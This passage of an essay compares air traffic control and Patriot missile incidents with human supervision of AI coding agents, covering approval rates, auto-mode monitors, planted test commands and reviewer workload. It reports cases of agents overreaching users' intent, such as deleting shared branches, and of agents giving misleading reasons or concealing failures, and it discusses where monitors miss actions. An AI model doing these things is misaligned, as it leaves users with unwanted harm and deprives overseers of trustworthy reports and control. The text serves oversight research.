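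The FAA is evaluating SMART for 90 days, until about December 20, before wider use. The letter asked what would count as success. If the FAA measures only delays, it could judge the trial a success without learning how SMART affects controllers' work.

### How an early plan narrows later choices

The letter also asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after their facility's managers have accepted it. By then, much of the decision may be irreversible.

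Suppose 50 flights an hour normally cross a sector, each taking 12 minutes. On average the controller has

50 × 12 ÷ 60 = 10 aircraft

at a time, and 72 seconds of attention for each flight. Storms are forecast elsewhere, so the software recommends sending another 15 flights an hour through this sector, and a manager agrees. The controller now has 13 aircraft at a time and about 55 seconds for each flight.

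The controller still chooses every instruction, and nobody has overruled any of them. But the altitudes above and below a climbing jet are more often occupied, and a turn away from one aircraft is more likely to lead toward another. Two hours earlier, someone could have kept some of the extra flights on the ground or rerouted them. Now that they are in the air, the controller can only slow them, hold them or ask neighboring sectors to take fewer, which moves the congestion elsewhere.

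The people who have time to reject the plan may not know what the controller knows. Command center staff can see the forecast traffic for the whole country, but they may not know that a trainee will be working this sector or that one of its radio channels has been unreliable. The controller knows these things but receives the traffic after the easiest alternatives are gone. Asking the controller's facility early would help, if the people who answer know the sector and are free to refuse.

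Planning can also give controllers more choices. If the software sends 15 flights an hour away from a busy sector, the controller there has more time and more free altitudes. The FAA promises this kind of relief, but also room for new airlines and more flights. If added flights fill the space that SMART frees, controllers could have as little room as before and would depend on the forecasts being right.

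This effect would not appear in a log of accepted and rejected recommendations, which would show that a manager accepted the plan and the controller handled the traffic. That looks like agreement. To find out whether controllers had lost room to act, the FAA would have to compare how many aircraft they handled, how late they resolved conflicts and how often they asked for relief, with and without SMART's changes.

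## What is known about people supervising AI agents in fast work

Most of the evidence on people supervising AI agents comes from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's programming interface. A developer gives a coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code a task in ordinary language. The agent then reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or asks a question, or until the developer interrupts it.

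Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked permission before it ran a command or changed a file. This is level 5 on Sheridan's scale, because nothing happens until the person approves. A developer who turns on automatic approval moves the agent to something like level 6, where it carries on unless someone stops it. Unlike a controller with two converging jets, a developer can take as long as they like to answer a permission prompt. The pressure on the developer comes from the number of prompts and the wish to get the work done.

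With automatic approval, the agent's speed matters more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. Each instruction set off an average of about 10 actions and 2,400 words of output. At 240 words a minute, reading that much takes

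2,400 ÷ 240 = 10 minutes,

while the median turn in the autonomy study lasted about 45 seconds. The comparison is rough because it sets an average against a median, but a developer who read everything would probably fall far behind the agent.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents, describes agents that completed consequential actions faster than anyone could reasonably react. Agents have also sometimes acted against their supervisors' wishes.

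### Approving, automating and interrupting

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

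That is plausible, but the interruptions may only replace refusals, since a user who approves each action can stop one by saying no. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching errors. In 32 percent the user supplied missing context or a correction, in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions may also have started out different from those who gave up after 10.

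Users of the coding tool Cursor have also moved toward automatic approval. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that the share who let agents commit code (record it in the project's history) without a manual step rose from 10 percent to around 40 percent in a month. The newsletter describes these developers as no longer checking the code themselves, but that is an overstatement, since they could still read it before release.

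Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64 percent often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent did this, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reviewing code and checking actions catch different dangers, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

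Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. All these findings are self-reported, and the researchers discarded nearly two-thirds of the 583 submissions as careless, duplicated or otherwise unusable.

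### Why a high approval rate proves little

Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), put the figure at 97 percent and took it as a sign that many users click through reflexively.

They may well do so, but the approval rate alone can't show that they do, just as controllers' acceptance rates couldn't. If one prompt in 1,000 asks for something dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refuses only that one approves 99.9 percent of prompts, a tenth of a percentage point less than the 100 percent approved by someone who never reads them. The actual rate is lower than both, presumably because people also refuse harmless actions they don't want.

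Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented, which Anthropic cites as evidence that they examine plans more closely. But users' preferences also matter most when they review a plan. Someone may reject a sound plan because they had another in mind, just as Westin's controllers sometimes rejected their own solutions.

People approve an agent's actions for several reasons, and a log of approvals doesn't show which one applied. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time, so repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust.

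Even a careful reader may be unable to judge an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports in that study. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt lacked information they needed; some reports involved both. The study collected reports of things that went wrong, so it doesn't show how often approval works.

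### One dangerous command among the prompts

Researchers can test whether people are checking an agent's requests by planting a bad one and seeing who refuses it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew it was a study but weren't told which behavior it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

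Anthropic tested "auto mode" on the same commands. In this mode, a separate AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the commands. The published figures are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
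| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the commands that auto mode missed, the testers caught

6 ÷ 116 ≈ 5 percent.

Adding the testers as a second check would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. If the testers and the software had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 that the software missed. They caught fewer, so commands that were hard for the software seem to have been hard for people too.

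The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify making auto mode the default for most subscribers. Still, the test is much more informative than an approval rate.

In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode's checker missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 8 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Consent is often ambiguous. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up old branches" may mean only the copies of the code on their own computer, but the agent starts deleting the shared ones.

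OpenAI made a similar change in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that approves actions outside the coding agent's restricted workspace in place of the user. Under such arrangements, people handle the exceptions. Claude Code, for instance, goes back to asking the user after auto mode has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. By then the task is already going badly, and the user may not have been following it.

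### Deciding in advance

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is to let people set rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

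Participants who decided whether to approve each action individually blocked about 60 percent of the overreach. Another group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things. That group blocked only about 40 percent.

The rules themselves let little through. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They approved 67 percent of the overreach they saw, compared with 40 percent in the group that had set no rules. Perhaps setting rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the experiment did not test this. Yan also recruited some extra participants only for the rules group, so the comparison is not fully random.

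The 60 percent success rate in Yan's study is far higher than the 14 percent among Anthropic's testers. One likely reason is that Yan's assistant overreached in 7 of 18 actions, which gave people many reasons to be suspicious, while the testers saw only one dangerous command. Yan's prompts also described each action in plain language. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the simulator experiments on controllers also have the problem of unrealistically frequent failures.

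Participants may also have disagreed with Yan about what counts as overreach. In the group that approved every action, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. If one leaves that action out, they blocked

138 ÷ 204 ≈ 68 percent.

### Errors in finished work

Besides answering prompts about single actions, users have to judge the result, and a reassuring signal can mislead them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a defect that the checks didn't catch. Participants were warned in the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

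Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. A silent conflict alert can encourage the same kind of misplaced reliance.

Skill at the task helped participants fix silent defects. Beginners in Python, the language used, fixed 17 percent of them, while advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This doesn't show that slowing down finds more errors, because repairing a defect also takes time.

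A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 comes from only six people, and overall it made no difference whether the silent defect came before or after the visible failure.

Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, the agent compared the cost of annual aquarium passes with daily tickets for a family. Ten of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's price and estimated it, and only three of the users noticed.

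The researchers then tried different summaries of the agent's work. Participants recognized 39 percent of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each summary was tested on different tasks, but participants' explanations support it. They often accepted a wrong answer because the steps leading to it looked reasonable.

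Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built their final display around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before. The study had only 12 participants, so a modest improvement in accuracy could easily have gone undetected. The increase in confidence is still a concern because a confident user has less reason to look again.

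### Auditing, monitoring and steering in a biology laboratory

In experiments like these, people judge whether a finished answer is right. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, examines how specialists decide what to check. Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a computational biology laboratory team that tests whether coding agents can carry out ordinary research tasks. They distinguish auditing an agent's work afterward, monitoring it live, and steering it beforehand through instructions and limits.

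The case for auditing came from an experiment on fruit flies. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging the speeds for each fly and then across the group. Its final numbers fell within the accepted range, but when the team examined its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so a check of the output alone would have passed the agent. The same method could have failed badly on other flies.

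Auditing takes time, though. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading the log at 240 words a minute would take half an hour.

For monitoring, the lead researcher showed them a simple plot of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. A glance at the plot can replace reading a long log, but it would miss some errors. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses them can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the lines still look right.

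Steering the agent meant deciding how much to tell it. Detailed instructions prevent some mistakes, but the person writing them has to foresee those mistakes and do part of the work. The team also worried that detailed instructions would give away the solution it was testing for. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with detailed instructions than with brief ones, but cost more to run.

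Passi and Singh conclude that people can intervene in time only if they understand the system, can see what it is doing, and can control it. These conditions overlap with the information, time, skill and means that a controller needs. Passi and Singh argue that companies tend to supply the means, such as a pause button, and neglect the rest.

Their cases explain well why errors escape notice, but don't show how often each practice catches one. The team also examined the records after the agents had run and didn't watch the agents continuously. So there is little evidence on live monitoring, and none of it comes from work in which someone had to act within seconds.

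### A minute to stop a Patriot missile

Military air defense is an older case with that kind of time pressure. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly jets. In March, one hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. Operators can set Patriot to fire only with their approval, or to fire automatically unless they stop it.

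A British board of inquiry examined the loss of the Tornado, and the Ministry of Defence released the board's findings in 2004. Patriot had classified the jet as a missile heading for the battery, and the jet had not responded to the electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The board found that the crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice at recognizing false alarms. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

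Waiting would have seemed dangerous to them, because the symbol on their screen wrongly indicated that a missile was about to hit their position. They also had a poor view of the wider traffic, because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticized the unreliable identification of friendly aircraft, the poor sharing of information between units, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. But Iraq fired few missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. With dozens of Patriot units watching those flights, at least one aircraft was likely to be misclassified even if such errors were very rare.

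The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, and said this would require changes to the software, displays and training. The crew that shot down the Tornado could already have held fire, so a veto alone would have changed little. Their display and training gave them little reason to doubt the symbol.

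## Which air traffic design choices can be applied to AI agents

Researchers have looked to civil aviation for ways to keep people who supervise AI from ending up like the Patriot crew, who had a veto but little reason to use it. In *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (2023), Microsoft researchers Sellen and Horvitz drew four warnings from aviation. People are poor at watching automation, struggle to take over from it suddenly, lose skills they don't practise, and trust its output too readily. In 1985, for example, the crew of a China Airlines 747 relied on the autopilot during an engine failure and became disoriented, and the plane fell 30,000 feet before they regained control.

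Sellen and Horvitz concluded that an AI system should behave like a co-pilot, who leaves final control to the pilot. A later version of *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* concedes that human control won't always produce the better result, but argues that it makes clear who is accountable. Aviation doesn't always give a person final control. A controller may reject a landing sequence that software suggests, but instructions from the collision-avoidance system TCAS override the controller's in the last half minute before a possible collision.

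*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) also uses air traffic control as one of four worked examples in its framework for human oversight. Under this framework, overseers must have the relevant information, notice it, interpret it correctly and be able to act, and the action must be feasible at that moment. The framework distinguishes between people who step in during operation, engineers who look for patterns over weeks, and compliance staff who enforce the rules. In the air traffic example, controllers can override a tool or switch it off, supervisors split and merge sectors as traffic changes, and engineers often run a software change in simulation for several incident-free weeks before anyone uses it.

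The example describes how oversight should work but doesn't measure whether it works that way in practice. It calls infeasible oversight "almost unheard of" in air traffic control, which is hard to reconcile with what the Zurich controller faced one night in 2002. Its list of conditions is still useful because each design choice in aviation depends on some of them, and AI agents meet some conditions much better than others.

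### Who prevails in an emergency

Giving TCAS precedence works because the two crews' maneuvers have to fit together, neither crew has time to compare sources, and TCAS usually has better information about the other aircraft than the controller does. People who supervise agents can also face the problem of making separate actions fit together. Suppose a faulty update has damaged a company's customer database. One engineer tells an agent to restore last night's copy, while another tells a second agent to repair the damaged records in place. Either plan would work alone, but together they could leave a mixture of old and repaired records that nobody can sort out.

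A company can decide beforehand whose instruction counts when instructions conflict. In 1998 the National Research Council recommended that designers of air traffic systems look for situations in which people or machines working together receive contradictory information. Companies that run several agents could look for such situations too.

Copying the red lights at runway crossings is easier to justify for AI agents than giving a machine the final decision, as aviation did with TCAS. With the lights, either the controller or the machine can stop a truck, but neither can send it across alone. A similar rule for agents would let any authorized person or monitoring program stop an action, and would require both to agree before it resumed. A mistaken stop would usually only cause a delay, as long as stopping is safe.

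### What made TCAS testable

TCAS chooses from a short list of vertical maneuvers, which according to Katz and colleagues must be simple enough for pilots to understand and fly under stress. The short list also makes TCAS much easier to test.

Before airlines got version 7.1 of TCAS II, the FAA simulated about 8.4 million encounters between pairs of aircraft, with maneuvers timed to cause as much trouble as possible. *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1* (Chludzinski, 2009) compares the results with those of version 7.0 and defines a near-collision as two aircraft passing with less than 100 feet of vertical separation.

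| Encounter | Near-collisions that 7.1 prevented | Near-collisions that 7.1 added |
|---|---|---|
| One crew ignores its advisory | 648 | 40 |
| The other aircraft has no TCAS | 223 | 18 |
| Both crews follow their advisories | 0 | 23 |

The new version of TCAS was meant to help when a crew ignored the system. It did much better in those cases and slightly worse when everyone obeyed. Chludzinski judged the 23 additional near-collisions undesirable but no cause for alarm, because most involved very fast climbs or descents and an unusual combination of equipment. The designers had withdrawn one part of the revision after earlier tests showed that it did more harm when both crews obeyed. ACAS Xa, the intended replacement for TCAS, went through 279 scripted encounters between real aircraft and then nine months of trial use across the United States.

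Nobody can test a general-purpose agent this thoroughly. If an agent could choose among just 20 commands at each step, a ten-step task would allow

20¹⁰ ≈ 10 trillion

different sequences, more than a million times the number of encounters in the TCAS study. Real commands can also contain any text the agent writes. And the TCAS testers could measure failure in feet, whereas if a user tells an agent to tidy up a project, whether deleting a folder is a failure depends on what the user meant.

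This is a strong reason not to treat TCAS's authority over controllers as a precedent for letting an agent's judgment outrank a person's. It matters less for the emergency controls around the agent, which can be few and simple. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that reviewers have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools, reverse actions that have not yet taken effect, or switch to manual operation. A company could rehearse those five controls against thousands of simulated failures without predicting everything the agent might do.

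### Evidence that doesn't come from the agent

TCAS can catch a controller's mistake because it gets its data from other aircraft's transponders and doesn't rely on what the controller believes. Supervisors of AI agents often lack such a source and may know only what the agent reports. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures.

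The Überlingen collision shows why a record of what was said is not enough to tell whether people followed a procedure. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes software that checks radio calls against procedures. The radio transcript alone does not show that the Tupolev crew departed from the TCAS rule. The software can detect this only by combining the controller's instruction and the TCAS advisories with the plane's observed descent. An agent's summary has the same limitation as the transcript. To find out whether an agent made a backup before deleting a file, the supervisor should look in the storage system, preferably at records the agent cannot edit.

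A second AI model can read far more of those records than a person can, but it may have the same weaknesses as the first. Suppose an agent's own checks and a monitor each miss 10 of every 100 harmful actions. About 1 of the 100 gets past both if their misses are independent, but 10 do if they miss the same actions. Reid and colleagues warn that AI evaluators can make the same errors as the systems they judge. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that monitoring agents face the same risks as the agents they watch, and that finding a problem doesn't prevent it. A monitor is therefore more useful if it can also block an action, as auto mode in Claude Code can.

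Even an independent monitor needs to show people when it has stopped working. The Zurich display didn't show that the visual conflict alert was off, and LaGuardia's system gave no alert because it couldn't track the truck. A monitor for agents should report when it has lost access to a log or can't interpret an action. High-risk actions should then wait until it recovers, which is usually easier to arrange in software than on a runway.

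### Trying an action before it takes effect

URET let a controller test a new route without changing the actual flight plan. This depended on good predictions of how aircraft would move over the next 20 minutes, current information about surrounding traffic, and enough time to look at the result.

Coding agents often meet these conditions better than air traffic control does. An agent can change a separate copy of a program and run the actual code there, whereas URET could only predict a flight. A reviewer can then look at a complete set of related changes, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend over approving small steps one at a time. A successful trial can still mislead reviewers, as when programmers overlooked defects in code that had passed its automatic checks. The copy may also differ from the live system, just as URET's predictions were wrong when controllers didn't enter their changes.

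Simulated trials are least useful when the result depends on how other people respond. An agent can show its user a draft email to 5,000 customers, but no test copy can show how they will react. Sending the email to 50 customers first would reveal more than a simulation and limit the damage if the message was wrong.

### When a supervisor can stop the clock

Gaube and colleagues note that aircraft "cannot be parked or paused" while a controller solves a problem. Software often can be, and this is the most helpful difference between the two kinds of work. A controller with two converging jets has about a minute, whereas a supervisor who pauses an agent may gain an hour to investigate and so doesn't need to react quickly.

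Pausing an agent can be dangerous when conditions keep changing or the agent has finished only half of a change. If an agent is moving a hospital's appointment system to a new server and has shut down the old one before starting the new one, stopping it leaves the staff with neither. Stopping an agent that is cutting off an intruder's access to a network may give the intruder more time, and stopping one that regulates a cooling system doesn't stop the heat. Stopping one agent in a group can also leave the others working from its unfinished results.

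The remedy is to make each step safe in itself, much as trainee controllers learn to do when ensuring separation. The agent moving the appointment system should start the new server and test it before shutting down the old one, so that a supervisor can stop it after any step. Sometimes no order of steps makes every stopping point safe, just as a truck can stop safely before a runway but not on it. In those cases, the company has to decide beforehand whether the agent should respond to an emergency by finishing, reversing the change or handing control to a particular person.

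*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency stop switches and rollbacks may not work for agents, particularly after irreversible actions. Once an agent has published a password, for example, nobody can make it secret again. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking for permission after an irreversible action as notification instead of control. The agent has to pause for permission before it acts, so someone must recognize in advance which actions can't be undone.

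### How much one person can review

Air traffic authorities limit a controller's load by dividing the airspace and, when it gets busy, splitting a sector between two people. The arithmetic for agents is just as unforgiving. As an illustration, suppose one person supervises 12 agents, each of which sends 10 requests an hour, and a proper review takes 40 seconds. The reviewer needs

12 × 10 × 40 ÷ 60 = 80 minutes

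of review time in every hour. In an hour of uninterrupted work they can handle 90 of the 120 requests. After four hours another 120 are waiting, which would take 80 minutes to clear even if no new ones arrived. If the agents send only two requests each, the reviewer needs

12 × 2 × 40 ÷ 60 = 16 minutes

an hour, and has time to investigate anything odd. Some requests will still have to wait. If they arrive at random, about 27 percent will come while the reviewer is busy with another. That does no harm if the agent waits for an answer, but it does if the agent goes ahead when nobody objects within a few seconds.

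Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. Controllers can keep some flights on the ground but can't slow the ones already in their sector by much, so a cap may work better for agents than for aircraft. Each agent in the example needs 6 minutes and 40 seconds of review an hour if it makes 10 requests. A reviewer who should spend no more than half of each hour on requests could supervise four agents.

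The cap needs to take effect automatically. At Washington, the supervisor had enough controllers to split the positions but left them combined, and the controller thought he could manage. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep adding agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that more autonomy can increase the number of systems one person supervises while leaving less time to intervene.

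Adding a second reviewer doesn't always halve the first reviewer's work. If six agents handle invoices and six handle customer questions, each reviewer can take one group with little need to coordinate. But if all 12 are changing the same program, each reviewer has to know what the other has approved. New sector boundaries create the same kind of coordination work for controllers.

### What grading requests gains and misses

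Cutting requests from 10 per agent to two requires a way to decide which eight don't need a person. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and send people those that are high-impact, irreversible, unfamiliar or uncertain, or that affect outsiders.

TCAS grades its warnings by the time left before closest approach, which it can calculate from distance and speed. After the Washington collision, the NTSB wanted tower alerts graded by severity as well. An agent's request has no comparable measure. Deleting a file may be trivial or disastrous, depending on whether another copy exists. Harm can also build up over steps that each look minor, as when an agent copies customer records into a folder and gives a contractor access to that folder the next day.

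Grading can still be worthwhile if it makes mistakes. In the example with 12 agents, the reviewer could keep up with all 120 requests only by spending 30 seconds on each. Suppose they catch half of the harmful ones at that pace, but would catch 80 percent of those they see if they had more time. Grading catches more overall if the share of harmful requests it sends to the reviewer exceeds

0.50 ÷ 0.80 = 62.5 percent.

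If 90 percent of harmful requests reach the reviewer, they catch 72 percent of the total instead of 50 percent. If only 60 percent reach the reviewer, they catch 48 percent, which is slightly worse for the company, even though the reviewer has a much calmer day and gives proper attention to everything they see.

The remaining danger is in the 96 requests an hour that nobody reads. The reviewer could check 12 of them at random in eight minutes. This would catch few of the harmful requests, but over several weeks it would show how often the grading was wrong. Without these checks, the company would learn that a harmful request had been missed only after it caused damage.

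People also need to see requests at the right level of detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says that someone who approves a general plan can't catch an error in one command, but someone who sees every command may miss the important one among hundreds. A good grading system would therefore have to pick out that command and show how it fits into the plan.

### Qualified people, relief and reports

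Controllers are qualified for the positions they work, and so are the colleagues who relieve them. Most people who approve an agent's actions are its users, with no license for the job and no colleague to relieve them. They also want the agent to finish, so they benefit from approving its actions. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend separating the roles of user and reviewer. They also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts for long-running or high-stakes work.

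An employer can introduce all of these without waiting for a national license. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that rules should require people to demonstrate that they can override a system, and that people should regularly practise working without it. Keeping the qualification current is probably harder than gaining it. A controller certifies on a sector whose routes and terrain change slowly, but a model update can change an agent's mistakes overnight. Reviewers would need a new test after major updates, based on the new version's failures.

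Employers can also plant known errors among the real requests, as Anthropic did in its study of permission prompts. The planted action must be impossible to carry out even if the reviewer approves it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. One miss is weak evidence, though. To estimate a catch rate of about 80 percent to within 10 percentage points, an employer needs roughly

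1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 62

planted errors. At two a day, that takes 31 working days for one reviewer. The results are better suited to comparing teams or procedures than to deciding who is tired this afternoon. Planted errors may have another benefit, because people probably check more carefully when they expect to find something. But they also turn supervision into surveillance of the supervisor, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could misuse the data to judge staff.

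Researchers, airlines and regulators study recorded TCAS advisories to look for problems in events that ended safely, not only in accidents. According to Katz and colleagues, this showed ACAS X's developers how to reduce unwanted alerts. Agents produce many logs, but companies rarely share them. According to Reid and colleagues, general incident databases record harms only once they are public, so they miss the subtle failures that companies discover and fix internally. Companies would also have to agree on what to report. The distance between two aircraft means the same thing everywhere, but companies may disagree about whether a failure was an agent error or a misunderstood request.

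### Whether the analogy flatters human oversight

The strongest objection to borrowing these design choices is that it makes human supervision of AI look better than it is. Controllers have years of training, direct the traffic themselves and work with machines that do a few well-understood tasks. Someone who clicks through an agent's requests has none of these advantages, and calling that person a supervisor may only make them the one who gets blamed. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so.

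Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." They apply Bainbridge's argument about lost practice to people who supervise agents. They also warn that if developers train agents on careless approvals, the agents may learn to produce whatever a tired reviewer accepts. On this view, adding human reviewers makes the system look safer while the reviewers become steadily less able to help.

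This argument is plausible, but the evidence for its long-term claims is weak. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from people using AI to write or code, or from developers' own accounts of losing concentration. Better evidence would require following the same people over time, as it would for controllers.

Aviation's most useful safeguards don't depend on people staying alert. Controllers take breaks because attention fades. TCAS exists because controllers sometimes miss a conflict, and crews follow it because they can't work out in five seconds whether it or the controller is right. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar approach, pointing out that breaks, rotation, separate roles, planted errors and later audits keep working even when the reviewer's judgment fails. Without these arrangements, calling the reviewer a supervisor would overstate their role.

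TCAS earned its precedence on one narrow task, after tests in which its failures could be counted. Crews who overrule it usually make things worse, which gives some support to the view that people should withdraw as AI systems become more reliable. An agent might earn similar precedence for a task as narrow as blocking payments to known fraudsters, but success there would be little evidence that it should overrule people elsewhere.

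Licensing reviewers and keeping them rested won't help if an agent can do irreversible harm faster than anyone can read its request and no independent check can block it. Gaube and colleagues accept that supervising several interacting agents in real time may be infeasible, and suggest building limits into such systems before they are deployed. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that oversight can be expensive enough to remove much of the benefit of an agent that works alone. A company in that position shouldn't count a human monitor as a safeguard, but it can give the agent less access or accept slower work.
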